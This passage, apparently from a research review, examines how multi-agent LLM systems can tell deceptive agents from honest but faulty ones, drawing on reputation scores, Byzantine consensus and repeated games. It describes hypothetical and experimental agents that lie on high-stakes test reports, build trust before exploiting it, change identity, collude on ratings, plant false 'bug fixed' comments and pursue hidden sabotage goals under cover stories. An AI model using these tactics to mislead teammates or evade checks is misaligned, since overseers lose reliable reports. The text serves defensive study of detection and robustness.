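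In the simulations, honest peers sent a bad file by mistake on 5% of requests. In the simplest attack, malicious peers sent one every time. With EigenTrust, about 10% of downloads were bad in networks where up to 70% of peers were malicious. However, a peer that always cheats is easy to tell from one that errs 5% of the time, and a deceiver that is truthful on most tasks is harder to identify.

### Fifty tasks, five of them important

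Suppose two testing agents each complete 50 tasks, of which 5 are important because a faulty change could stop customers from paying. The first agent is honest and makes 5 errors, all on routine tasks. The second reports truthfully on every routine task and lies about the 5 important ones. Each has 45 true reports and 5 false ones, so each scores 46/52, or 0.88.

An obvious repair is to make important tasks count for more. Jøsang and Ismail allow for this by letting the weight of each rating depend on the value of the transaction, so that an agent cannot earn a high score from trivial ones. If each important task counts as ten routine ones, the two agents come apart. But the score cannot separate the deceiver from a third agent, which is honest and finds the important tasks too hard:

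| Agent | Weighted true reports | Weighted false reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, five errors on routine tasks | 40 + 50 = 90 | 5 | 0.94 |
| Deceiver, five lies on important tasks | 45 | 50 | 0.47 |
| Honest, five errors on important tasks | 45 | 50 | 0.47 |

If five errors fell at random among 50 tasks, they would all land on the important ones only about once in 2.1 million cases. So something about those tasks is causing the false reports, but it could again be either temptation or difficulty. The formula doesn't account for either, so a larger weight only lowers both scores.

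The weighted score still rightly leads the coding agent to rely on neither of these agents for important work. But the score also varies more by chance, because it counts 5 important outcomes as if they were 50. An honest agent that errs on a tenth of all tasks has a 41% chance of making at least one error on the five important ones. If one of its five errors is on an important task, its score is 0.85 instead of 0.94.

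Comparing agents on the same tasks would help more. If three other testing agents also misreport the payment tests, the tests are probably confusing. If the others all report them correctly, difficulty is a less likely explanation, though this agent may just be less capable. But most teams divide up their work, so there is seldom a second report to compare.

### Building trust, changing names and rating falsely

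An agent that understands how a score works can exploit it. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly through honest sales and partly by praising one another. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

The formula shows how many lies an agent with a good record can tell before it loses trust. Suppose the coding agent accepts reports from any teammate that scores at least 0.8, and learns the truth soon after each one. A testing agent with 45 true reports and no false ones scores 0.98. If it then starts lying, the coding agent will accept 11 false reports in a row before the score drops below 0.8. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, it will accept only 2, but three true reports then bring the score back to 0.8, and the testing agent can lie again. Forgetting also makes false alarms more common,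 since a second honest error within eight tasks of the first is enough to push a good agent's score below 0.8. An agent that errs on a tenth of its tasks has a 57% chance of erring again within eight tasks of any given error.

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this attack in teams of language models. Ten agents answered the same questions, and a program combined their answers, giving more weight to agents with better records. Three of the ten behaved well until they had built up a good reputation, and then some or all of them gave wrong answers. MiniRep defends against this by checking each current answer as well as the agent's record. It measures how much other agents agree with the answer, grouping copies of the same model so that their agreement isn't counted as independent, and uses a small language model to judge whether the answer looks correct.

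Eight trials of this attack on programming problems compared MiniRep with seven other methods, including the beta score and EigenTrust. MiniRep did better than the best of them in five trials, tied in two and did worse in one. The wins were by one to three problems out of 100, which could easily be chance. On competition mathematics, MiniRep scored an average of 7.6 percentage points above the best alternative across seven kinds of attack. But it was also 7.5 points ahead when nobody attacked, so most of that lead probably came from choosing better answers in general.

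Zhang and colleagues worry that a few well-regarded agents could outvote an honest majority, and give an example with three attackers and seven honest agents. If the weights were simple beta scores, the attackers could win only if the honest agents' average score were below about 0.43. The danger is greater when the outcome depends on one agent's report, as it does with the testing agent.

An agent with a bad score can also start again under a new name. The deceiver at 0.47 would gain by doing so, since the beta formula gives every newcomer 0.5. Jøsang and Ismail avoid this problem by assuming that agents cannot change identity. Kamvar and colleagues start newcomers at zero, so a new name brings no advantage over a bad reputation. But then nobody would ever choose an honest newcomer, so they pick a peer with zero trust 10% of the time to give newcomers a chance to prove themselves. A team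 could instead try out new agents on tasks where a false report would do little harm.

Ratings can be false. Yu and Singh report in *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* that eBay ratings are almost always positive and that buyers' ratings correlate closely with sellers'. This suggests that people return favours and retaliate against criticism. Weighting ratings by the rater's own reputation helps only if agents that do good work also rate honestly. Kamvar and colleagues make that assumption, but they also describe an attack that violates it. One group of peers supplies only genuine files and uses the trust it earns to vouch for a second group that supplies fakes. A reviewing agent could likewise do careful reviews for months while vouching for a deceptive testing agent.

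### Separate scores for competence and integrity

A single reputation score combines how well an agent works with how honestly it reports, so an agent that struggles and one that deceives can both score 0.47. The struggling agent could move to easier tasks or get help with the hard ones, while the deceiver needs checking on any task where it might gain from lying. A team could therefore keep one score for competence, which every failure lowers, and another for integrity, which falls only when there is evidence that the agent misled somebody.

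*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) is the nearest published design, and proposes a reputation system for marketplaces of software agents. Each agent has a separate "card" for each type of work, so success at finding ordinary bugs does not raise its standing as a security auditor. In the paper's example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with 92% success, but only automatic scanners have checked its 10 security audits. Another has completed 50 debugging tasks, but human experts have checked its 30 security audits and found 85% of them successful. A single score would favour the first agent for an important audit, but with separate cards the second gets the job because it has done more audits and they were checked more rigorously.

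Separate scorecards for routine and important work would distinguish the deceiver in the 50-task example from the honest agent with five routine errors, without any weighting. The deceiver would score 0.98 on routine work and 0.14 on important work, while the honest agent would score 0.87 and 0.86. But the honest agent that finds important tasks too hard would have the same two scores as the deceiver.

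Each entry on a card also has an integrity field, which records later disputes, reversals and penalties, and could in principle be used to tell those two agents apart. However, Chishti and colleagues let an integrity violation lower the score on the same card, so anyone who reads only the score still cannot tell dishonesty from poor work. Zhang and colleagues likewise record answer quality and suspicious behaviour separately, then combine them into one weight.

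Even with two fully separate scores, somebody has to decide which one a false report should lower. The reliability of an integrity score depends on the evidence that the agent knew its report was false, and the outcome of the task does not provide that evidence. Zhang and colleagues use a small classifier to detect signs such as an attempt to override instructions or an unexpected change of answer during discussion. But a testing agent that falsely writes "all tests pass" may show neither sign, and an agent that changes its answer may have found its own mistake.

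### Where the evidence comes from

The beta formula also requires someone to find out whether each report was true. This is often difficult in a team of language models, because the visible result is a joint answer or a finished program, and it may be unclear which agent caused a fault.

One solution is to have another model assign the credit. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give each agent a credibility score that usually starts at 0.5. After each question, a judge rates the team's answer with a reward between −1 and 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. The new score is

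old score × (1 + *η* × contribution × reward),

where *η* sets how fast scores change. When the team answers correctly, the agents that contributed most gain most, and when it fails they lose most. A model that coordinates the team sees the scores when it writes the next answer.

In teams with three saboteurs and two honest agents, the scores usually improved accuracy. With Qwen2.5 agents, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 65% to 75.5%. But a simple majority vote did even better on such problems, apparently because the judge made mistakes in dividing credit. Replacing the judge with a much weaker model cut the team's accuracy by 54%. On programming problems, the usual judge often rewarded code that did not work. The scored teams solved at most 16% of a sample of 50, compared with 32% for a single agent working before any discussion. Even a perfect judge would punish an honest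 agent that persuaded the team to accept a wrong answer just as it would punish a saboteur.

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) scores individual messages. The system feeds each message to a separate language model and measures that model's attention weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each part of a text influences what the model computes next. Six simple classifiers use these weights to estimate whether the message is inaccurate, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written, but none of them estimates the sender's intent. The system blocks any message that fails a test, and removes an agent if more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 questions have failed.

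The classifiers flagged between 77% and 90% of messages from attackers, and between 7% and 10% of messages in runs without an attack. The removal rule removed every attacker and no honest agents. This accuracy depends on attackers misbehaving nearly all the time. The deceiver in the 50-task example lies in only 10% of its reports, so it would have far fewer than 80% of its messages flagged. Its lies would also be clear, relevant and well written. The system can check doubtful facts with a web search, but it can't find the result of a private test run that way.

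Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, let the receiving model read the record for itself. They first found that small models given both the history and the current answers made little use of the history. When they made the reliable teammate wrong and the unreliable one right, accuracy hardly changed in most cases. So they split the work into two steps. The model first reads only its teammates' past answers and writes a profile of who is reliable. It then receives the new question, the new answers and the profile, but not the history.

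This worked well when one of four teammates was always right and the others always wrong. Gemini 3 Flash went from 87.8% to 98.9% on 90 general knowledge questions when it could also see its teammates' reasoning. But a model that makes better use of a record also loses more accuracy when the record is misleading. Gemini's accuracy fell by more than 40% when the trusted teammate began answering incorrectly. An agent that builds trust in order to exploit it would do more damage to Gemini than to a model that ignored its teammates' records.

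### What made the agents malicious

These studies all concern "malicious", "adversarial" or "deceptive" agents, but the words cover very different things. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) has the attacker that most resembles a strategic deceiver.

| Study | How the experimenters made an agent malicious | More than wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | Told it to insert subtle errors and hide its role | A little, since it had to conceal its role |
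| He and colleagues | Put errors into its instructions, its output or its messages in transit | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Told it to add small errors that led to a wrong answer, in every round | No |
| Chishti and colleagues | No experiment | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Replaced or edited its answers, sometimes after a period of good behaviour | Only in timing and coordination |
| Sarker and colleagues | Gave it a secret goal and a cover story | Yes |

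In most of these experiments, an incompetent agent could have produced much the same record as the malicious one. Zhou and colleagues in effect tested this by running a second version in which the bad teammates were weaker models trying to answer correctly. Their method treats malicious and weaker agents alike, which is reasonable when the only aim is a correct answer. One of He and colleagues' attacks alters messages in transit, so a system that removes the apparent sender may remove an honest agent. The prompted saboteurs also did not always persist, as Ebrahimi and colleagues report that these agents sometimes switched to the correct answer during discussion, perhaps because the honest agents had persuaded them.

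Sarker and colleagues studied negotiation, where no answer is simply right or wrong. Five agents represented parties such as a company, a ministry and a local community, and bargained over a project for up to 15 rounds. A deal needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly wanted the talks to fail, and could reject reasonable offers or propose unpopular ones as long as its public explanations fit its cover. The same five agents played 20 games in a row, and each kept a private trust score for every other agent, which carried over between games.

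One way of setting the scores was an adapted beta formula. After each game, the model listed each party's helpful and unhelpful acts, and a program updated the counts with a forgetting factor of 0.9. In the main setting, which included two honest agents that bargained hard, agents using this method gave the saboteur the lowest trust in 89.5% to 95.4% of assessments, compared with about 25% for guessing. The saboteur ranked lowest mainly because the agents came to trust the honest parties, who ended with scores between 0.75 and 0.80. The saboteur ended between 0.42 and 0.51, about where a newcomer starts, so a receiver could not tell a saboteur from a newcomer by that score alone.

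Of all the agents in these studies, the hard bargainers come closest to being honest but looking deceptive, because they, like the saboteurs, turned down offers that met their minimum terms. Some agents confused the two. When Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the others with a fixed checklist of behaviours such as blocking votes, only 27% to 30% of its votes on proposals from parties it distrusted concerned the saboteur. Most of the rest concerned honest hard bargainers. Every team contained exactly one saboteur, which counted as detected if it ranked lowest. The experimenters did not run teams without a saboteur, in which an honest party would normally rank lowest.

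Knowing whom to distrust was also not enough to improve the negotiations. In teams with one hard bargainer, agents based on Grok 4.1 Fast reached a deal in 45.5% of games without trust scores and in 35.5% with beta scores but no advice on using them. With both scores and advice, they reached a deal in 68.5%. With the same advice but random scores, they reached a deal in 55.5%, so the information in the scores mattered as well as the advice. Gemini formed more accurate trust scores than Grok but gained less from them. Without advice, honest agents sometimes expected the saboteur to reject a deal that was acceptable to them, so they voted against it too. Four votes would have passed the deal without the saboteur, so it failed because of their own votes.

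## Reaching agreement when some agents are faulty

A coding agent that doubts its testing agent could ask several testing agents for the same report and act on what most of them say. Engineers have studied this approach for decades, because systems such as missile defences have to keep working when one of their computers fails. Their methods let a group act correctly without knowing why a member sent false information, and often without knowing which member did.

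### Three generals and one traitor

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes the generals of one army camped around an enemy city, able to communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, but any general, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

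Suppose there are three generals and at most one is a traitor. The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. The lieutenants then compare orders, and Lieutenant 2, the traitor, claims he was told to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has to attack, because the loyal commander ordered it.

Suppose instead that the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2, now loyal, truthfully reports that his order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has received the same two messages as before, so he must again attack. Lieutenant 2 has received an order to retreat from the commander and a report of an order to attack from Lieutenant 1, so by the same reasoning he must retreat. The two loyal lieutenants act differently, and no rule for three generals can prevent this.

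Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes his order on to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, "attack" from Lieutenant 2 and "retreat" from Lieutenant 3. If Lieutenant 3 is lying, the majority matches the loyal commander's order. If instead the commander sent Lieutenant 3 a different order, all three lieutenants are loyal and hold the same three versions, so they all attack. Either way, Lieutenant 1 acts correctly without ever finding out whether Lieutenant 3 lied.

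Lamport and colleagues' generals stand for processors in a computer system, and a traitor stands for a processor that fails in any way. Engineers now use the term *Byzantine fault* for any departure from a protocol (the agreed rules for exchanging messages), whatever its cause. One such fault is *equivocation*, sending contradictory statements to different parties, as the treacherous commander does.

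### How many machines a group needs

Lamport and colleagues proved that, with unsigned messages, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 generals to withstand *f* traitors. Machines that only crash are easier to handle, because they stop responding but never send anything false. A group usually needs 2*f* + 1 machines to withstand *f* crashes. The same argument gives both numbers for a network where messages may take an unpredictable time to arrive.

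Of *n* machines, *f* may never answer, and nobody can tell a crashed machine from a slow one. The group therefore has to decide after hearing from only *n* − *f* machines. Suppose one set of *n* − *f* machines approves a change to the shared program and another set later considers rejecting it. The two sets have at least *n* − 2*f* machines in common, and at least one of these must truthfully report the earlier decision. If machines only crash, any machine that answers is truthful, so one is enough:

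*n* − 2*f* ≥ 1, or *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1.

If faults are Byzantine, up to *f* of the shared machines may give each set a different story. The overlap must then contain at least one more:

*n* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1, or *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

For one fault, that means three machines if they can only crash and four if they can also lie. For two faults, it means five or seven. Both figures change with the assumptions:

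| Fault | Delivery of messages | Machines needed for *f* faults |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | By a known deadline | *f* + 1 |
| Crash | Unpredictable, but eventually prompt | 2*f* + 1 |
| Byzantine, unsigned messages | By a known deadline | 3*f* + 1 |
| Byzantine, signed messages | By a known deadline | 2*f* + 1 |
| Byzantine, signed messages | Unpredictable, but eventually prompt | 3*f* + 1 |

Signatures help because they limit what a traitor can say about others. If nobody can forge the commander's signature, Lieutenant 2 cannot invent an order to retreat. And if the commander signs two different orders, both lieutenants soon have proof. Three generals can then reach agreement even if one is a traitor, and *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) gives the general figure of 2*f* + 1 generals for *f* traitors. With signatures, a group can pass on one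 commander's order despite any number of traitors, but when members vote on their own reports, the honest ones must still be in the majority.

In all these results, *f* counts both liars and broken machines. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2006) describes the approach as masking a limited number of failures. Classical consensus tolerates deception without diagnosing it, so a team that uses it can act at once and never has to accuse an honest agent. But nobody repairs or removes the faulty agent. If more agents go wrong and the total exceeds *f*, the guarantee no longer holds, and the team gets no warning.

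Lamport and colleagues consider the cause of a fault only when they discuss how to make signatures hard to forge. A processor that malfunctions at random will produce a valid signature only by luck, so a simple arithmetic scheme is enough. If a malicious person controls the processor, the scheme has to withstand deliberate attempts to break it, which requires cryptography.

Honest errors also reduce the number of deceptive agents a group can tolerate. Suppose seven testing agents are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, and their designers count a wrong report as a fault. Seven agents can tolerate two faults, but even if none of them is deceptive, there is about a 15% chance that three or more will be wrong on a given task. If one of the seven always lies, the group can tolerate only one honest error among the other six, and they will make more than one on about 34% of tasks.

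### Designs that separate kinds of fault

Treating every fault as the worst kind is expensive, so some designers sort faults into classes. In 1988, Philip Thambidurai and You-Keun Park proposed a *hybrid* model with three. Everybody can recognise a benign fault, such as silence or a garbled message. A machine with a symmetric fault sends the same wrong value to everyone, and a machine with an asymmetric fault sends different values to different machines. With *b* benign, *s* symmetric and *a* asymmetric faults, and *r* rounds of passing messages on (at least as many as there are asymmetric faults), a group needs

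*n* > 2*a* + 2*s* + *b* + *r*.

With one fault of each kind and one round, this comes to seven machines, while treating all three faults as Byzantine would take ten. But the fault classes describe only what other machines receive, not why they receive it. A testing agent that sends the whole team the same false report has a symmetric fault, whether it misread the log or hid the failures.

The Byzantine-altruistic-rational model, which Amitanand Aiyer and colleagues introduced in 2005, comes closer to distinguishing members by motive. Altruistic members follow the protocol even against their own interest, rational members depart from it whenever they would gain, and Byzantine members depart from it for any other reason. The designer tries to arrange the rewards so that rational members gain nothing by cheating, and then only has to tolerate the Byzantine ones. A team could apply the same idea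 by giving a testing agent as much credit for reporting failures as for reporting a clean result.

That would remove one temptation to lie without anyone having to identify the agents that would have given in to it. However, the designer has to know what rational members want. The model also counts both an agent with a hidden goal and an agent with a broken tool as Byzantine, so it cannot separate the cases that are hardest to tell apart.

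*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) detects faults instead of masking them. Each computer keeps a log of every message it sends and receives. The messages are signed, and each log entry depends on the one before, so nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. Other computers act as witnesses. They run a correct copy of the program on the logged inputs and compare its outputs with the messages the computer sent. If the two differ, the signed log is evidence that anyone can check. A computer that fails to answer is only suspected, since the network may be slow, and it can clear itself by answering later.

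The system guarantees that if a fault affects a correct computer, the others will eventually trace it to the computer responsible. It also guarantees that a correct computer can defend itself against a false accusation. This would help the testing agent that relayed a broken tool's output in good faith, because the log would show that the false result came from the tool.

The comparison works only for programs that always produce the same output from the same input, and agents built on language models often don't. A team could still check a testing agent's report against the logged test results. If the log contains two failures and the agent reported none, it contradicted results it had access to. The log would not show whether the agent had misread the results or hidden them.

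### What a signed contradiction proves

The cryptocurrency network Ethereum has different penalties for different faults. Its *validators* are computers whose owners have locked up a deposit for the right to vote on which transactions the network accepts. A validator that is offline loses roughly what it would have earned by voting. One that signs two contradictory votes loses part of its deposit, and the network expels it.

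The difference reflects how often each fault has an innocent cause. Machines often go offline, but correctly installed software should never sign contradictory votes. An attacker who wanted to rewrite the network's history would have to sign many such votes, so Ethereum also raises the penalty when many validators commit the same fault within a few weeks. An isolated offender loses a small share of its deposit, but if validators holding a third of all deposits are caught together, each loses its whole deposit.

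Contradictory votes do happen by accident. A careful operator may keep a backup machine with a copy of the validator's key. If the backup starts up while the main machine is still running, both will vote, and their votes will eventually conflict. In April 2023, the network penalised 11 validators run by the company RockLogic for the staking service Lido. Lido's investigation found that the same keys had been active on two sets of machines. The signatures proved that somebody had used those keys to break the rule, but an attacker's signatures would have looked the same.

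The larger penalty for simultaneous faults has the same weakness. An operator that makes one configuration mistake across hundreds of validators will produce hundreds of violations at once, which resembles a coordinated attack.

Ethereum's rule can still be sensible. Contradictory votes can do the same damage whatever their cause, and the penalty gives operators a reason to be careful with backups. An exemption for accidents would also let any attacker claim one. But a penalty that makes sense as a deterrent is not evidence of the punished party's motive.

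Suppose the testing agent sends the coding agent a signed message that all tests passed, and sends a reviewing agent a signed message that two failed. It may be deceiving the coding agent, or it may have run unreliable tests twice and got different results. Two copies of the agent may also have been working under one name, each correctly reporting its own run. Lamport and colleagues give a similar example from hardware. If two processors read a working clock just as it advances, one may get the old time and the other the new.

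Agents can rule out some of these explanations by including the time, program version and test run number in every signed report. Two different results for the same run would be much harder to explain innocently. But the method catches only deceivers that contradict themselves, so it would miss a testing agent that tells everyone the same lie.

### When the whole group is wrong

A group can follow its protocol perfectly and still agree on something false. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty radar may supply meaningless data, and that their solution only ensures that every processor uses the same readings. They recommend several separate radars as well as several processors. Similarly, seven agents that all read one faulty test log will agree on the wrong result.

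If seven agents are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong only when at least four of them err on the same question. The probability is

Σ (from *k* = 4 to 7) C(7, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(7−*k*) ≈ 0.033,

or about 3%, where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* agents are wrong. If the agents always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and the other six add nothing.

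Real groups will usually be somewhere in between. Suppose that something misleads all seven agents on 10% of questions, and that they err independently on the rest, with each agent wrong on 20% of questions overall. The majority is then wrong about 10% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, a unanimous answer is wrong about 20% of the time, which makes it no more reliable than a single agent's answer.

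Shared errors can also make an honest agent look faulty. If a confusing line in the log misleads six of seven testing agents, the one that read it correctly will be the only one to disagree. A monitor that treated disagreement with the majority as a sign of deception would then suspect the correct agent.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system meant to protect a group's judgement against dishonest judges. Several "worker" models answer a question independently, and "evaluator" models score each answer for five qualities, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. The system combines each answer's scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and selects the answer with the highest combined score. Like an ordinary median, the geometric median limits how far a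 minority of extreme scores can shift the result.

Jo and Park created the Byzantine workers' answers by inserting advertisements into normal answers and changing numbers at random. The Byzantine evaluators gave full marks to the Byzantine worker and zero to everyone else. On one question with eight honest evaluators, a correct answer still won when Jo and Park added six Byzantine evaluators, but the Byzantine worker won when they added seven. The seven were a minority, but they all gave the same scores, while the honest evaluators disagreed.

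The honest evaluators also shared some errors. On the question Jo and Park show in detail, eight evaluators from four developers scored ten answers. An honest but wrong answer got a combined score of 83.0, higher than two correct answers, which got 80.4 and 55.6. The answer with the advertisements got 28.5. A deceiver that took care to write well would probably produce an answer more like the wrong one that scored 83.0 than the one with advertisements, and the evaluators might not notice anything wrong.

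The system chose the right answer to 71 of 100 exam questions. Jo and Park report 64 and 50 correct answers for systems that vote on a leader's proposal, but they didn't hold the votes. They based these figures on an assumption about how good an answer such a vote would accept.

### Language models that fail to agree

No agent equivocated in Jo and Park's experiments or in five others on groups of language models, even though equivocation is what makes a fourth general necessary. These experiments show how models respond to teammates that are wrong or hostile, but they don't test the classical bounds. The experimenters also differed widely in what they used as a Byzantine agent.

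In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer gave groups of models a simple task. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50 and had no reason to prefer it to any other. In every round, the agents announced a number with a justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A group succeeded if all its honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

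Even without a saboteur, only 41.6% of 600 games succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% with the larger model, Qwen3-14B, and 15.8% with the smaller Qwen3-8B. It also fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16. Warning Qwen3-14B agents in the prompt that saboteurs might be present, when there were none, lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1% and roughly doubled the time they needed to agree.

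The researchers then added between one and four saboteurs, models secretly instructed to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative, to groups of eight honest agents. These saboteurs came closer to strategic deception than most of the stand-ins. Success fell further, nearly always because the group ran out of time and hardly ever because it settled on a bad number. The voting rule made stalling easy. With four saboteurs among twelve agents, the game could stop only if all eight honest agents voted to stop or a saboteur joined them.

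A stalled discussion is weak evidence of sabotage, since groups without a saboteur often ran out of time too. The experiment had no honest but defective agent, such as one that announced numbers at random, so it cannot show whether deliberate disruption looks different from a malfunction.

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou had three language models play a game with a saboteur that had no intentions, because it was a fixed script. Each of the four players chose to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four hunted the stag, each scored 10. Otherwise, those who hunted the stag scored 0. A player who hunted a hare always scored 3. Before choosing, each player broadcast one word. The script always broadcast "stag" and then hunted a hare.

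The group could never succeed with such a player, so the result of interest is how the other players responded. In the first round, the models hunted the stag 98% of the time. The rate fell to 43% in the second round, after they had seen the script's action contradict its promise, and was 38% in the fifth. In games without the script, the rate fell only to 85%.

The researchers describe the script's behaviour as strategic deception. But under Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition, the script did not deceive anyone, because it would have announced "stag" whatever the others were going to do. An honest agent with a faulty connection between its decision and its move could have produced the same record. A similar mismatch occurred in 29 of 12,600 cases, where a model's written reasoning stated one choice and its answer gave the other. In one, DeepSeek reasoned that hunting the stag was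 safest and then chose the hare.

El Mir and colleagues also found that suspicion can do as much harm as a saboteur. They ran games without the script in which each player saw only its two neighbours' words. All four players hunted the stag in 100% of rounds when the prompt didn't mention this restriction, and in 5% when it did. They conclude that models cooperate less once they start thinking about what they cannot see. However, the prompt that explained the restriction also asked "Is it safe to cooperate?", which could have caused much of the drop. In the kitchen experiment by Heo and colleagues, an instruction to look for a culprit also reduced the output of teams that had none.

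### Weak models as stand-ins for traitors

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a team of seven language models can tolerate six Byzantine agents, when the classical limit for seven is two. In its method, each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. In one version the agents state their own confidence, and in another the researchers estimate it with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations.

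However, the six "Byzantine" agents were weaker models trying to answer correctly. In the version with stated confidence, they were copies of GPT-3.5-turbo, and the honest agent was GPT-4o-mini. When all seven could communicate with one another, their average accuracy on ten mathematics questions was 70% before any discussion. Even if GPT-4o-mini got every question right, the other six must have averaged at least 65%. The method raised accuracy to 90%.

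The version with probes, which used two Llama models, raised accuracy from 14.3% to 100%. One reliable agent and six that were always wrong would produce the starting figure. The researchers had picked the ten questions to separate strong models from weak ones. The result suggests that confidence can help a group find its most capable member, at least on such questions. It doesn't break the classical limit, which applies to guarantees against every possible behaviour, including lying about one's confidence.

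Lee, Yun and colleagues tested that lie in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026). Their teams had four strong models, two weak ones and one adversary, which submitted a weak model's answers and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. When the teams used Zheng and colleagues' method and every agent could communicate with every other, the strong models' accuracy fell from 81% to 50% on 100 mathematics problems, and from 78% to zero on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

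Lee and colleagues propose that each agent score the answers it receives from its teammates, throw out up to three that score lower than its own, and revise its answer using the rest. With this method, the strong models' accuracy on the same two sets of problems fell only from 81% to 78% and from 74% to 67%. However, an agent that is too sure of a wrong answer may throw out the correct ones.

The paper divides Byzantine agents into faulty ones, which follow the protocol but make mistakes, and adversarial ones, which do not follow it. It states that teammates cannot tell the two apart, and the method does not require them to. In one comparison, the researchers kept four strong models and gradually replaced the weak ones with adversaries. The majority of honest agents was right on 26, 25 and 28 of 30 problems with one, two and three adversaries respectively, so replacing weak but honest models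 with dishonest ones made no clear difference.

The adversary was simple, though. Its answers came from a weak model, so an honest weak model that was always overconfident could have sent the same messages. The two might behave differently over several rounds. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, discussion raised the weak models' accuracy from 42% to 55%, while the adversary never changed its approach. Lee and colleagues therefore call faulty agents "temporary" Byzantine agents. Willingness to accept corrections could be a sign of honesty, but they did not test this. A more careful adversary could also accept corrections whenever nothing important was at stake.

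### Altered agents and altered messages

Huang, Zhou and colleagues, in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), come closest to comparing deliberate faults with accidental ones. In one condition, they rewrote an agent's instructions so that it did its normal job but added errors its teammates were unlikely to notice. In the other, they left the agent alone and altered its messages after it wrote them, by default putting errors into a fifth of the lines. The agent in this second condition doesn't know its messages are false, so its errors are honest.

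They tested altered agents and altered messages on six published team designs and four kinds of task. With GPT-3.5, the altered agents lowered performance by 11.4% and the altered messages by 12.1%. With GPT-4o, the figures were 18.2% and 11.3%. The researchers explain that GPT-3.5 agents tended to lose track of their instructions to cause errors, especially when teammates asked for corrections, while GPT-4o agents followed them more consistently. This suggests that deliberate sabotage becomes more harmful than accidental error as models improve. But the altered agents chose how many errors to make, so the two conditions did not contain equal numbers of errors.

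The altered agents could also add false reassurance. In one case, a team noticed a bug in some code, but accepted the same faulty code once a comment said the bug had been fixed. Such comments misled all six team designs. Random corruption of a message is unlikely to produce such a comment, so false reassurance is better evidence of deception than a bug is. Still, an honest agent that wrongly believed it had fixed the bug would write the same comment.

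Altered messages sometimes improved the result. An obvious error could prompt a teammate to ask for another look at the code, and the agent that wrote it would then fix an older mistake as well. In some teams, raising the share of faulty lines in a message from 40% to 60% improved performance because teammates began to notice the errors. A deceiver that wants its errors to survive therefore has a reason to avoid obvious ones.

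Performance also depended on how the team was arranged. It fell by 23.7% in teams that passed work along a chain, 10.5% in teams where all agents talked as equals, and 5.5% in teams where a higher-level agent could compare several versions of the work. A coding agent and a single testing agent form a chain, and they have no other version to compare the report against.

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. They told every agent to challenge work that looked wrong, and they added an inspector that checked and corrected all messages. One chain-like programming team solved 76.2% of its problems when nothing was wrong. An altered agent reduced this to 43.3%, and altered messages reduced it to 40.9%. With both remedies, the team recovered to 75.0% and 73.8% respectively, without having to work out whether the errors were deliberate.

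## Accidents and betrayals in repeated games

A coding agent with only one testing agent cannot use a majority vote to reject a false report. But if the two will work together again, it can withhold its own effort until the testing agent behaves better. This deters a deceptive teammate, but it can ruin a partnership with an honest one that made a mistake. Game theorists study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is simple enough that they can calculate the exact effect of one accident.

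### One accident between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose the two agents check each other's work in every round. An agent *cooperates* by checking carefully and *defects* by skipping the check. If both cooperate, each scores 3, and if both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. In any single round an agent scores more by defecting, whatever its partner does, but two agents that always cooperate score more than two that always defect.

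*Tit-for-tat* is a simple strategy for playing this game many times. The agent cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did in the round before. Two such agents cooperate forever if nothing goes wrong.

Now add *trembles*, which are accidental actions that differ from the ones the agents intended. In round 3, the testing agent means to check the work, but its tool fails and no check takes place:

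| Round | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| Testing agent | Cooperates | Defects by accident | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Scores | 3 and 3 | 0 and 5 | 5 and 0 | 0 and 5 | 5 and 0 |

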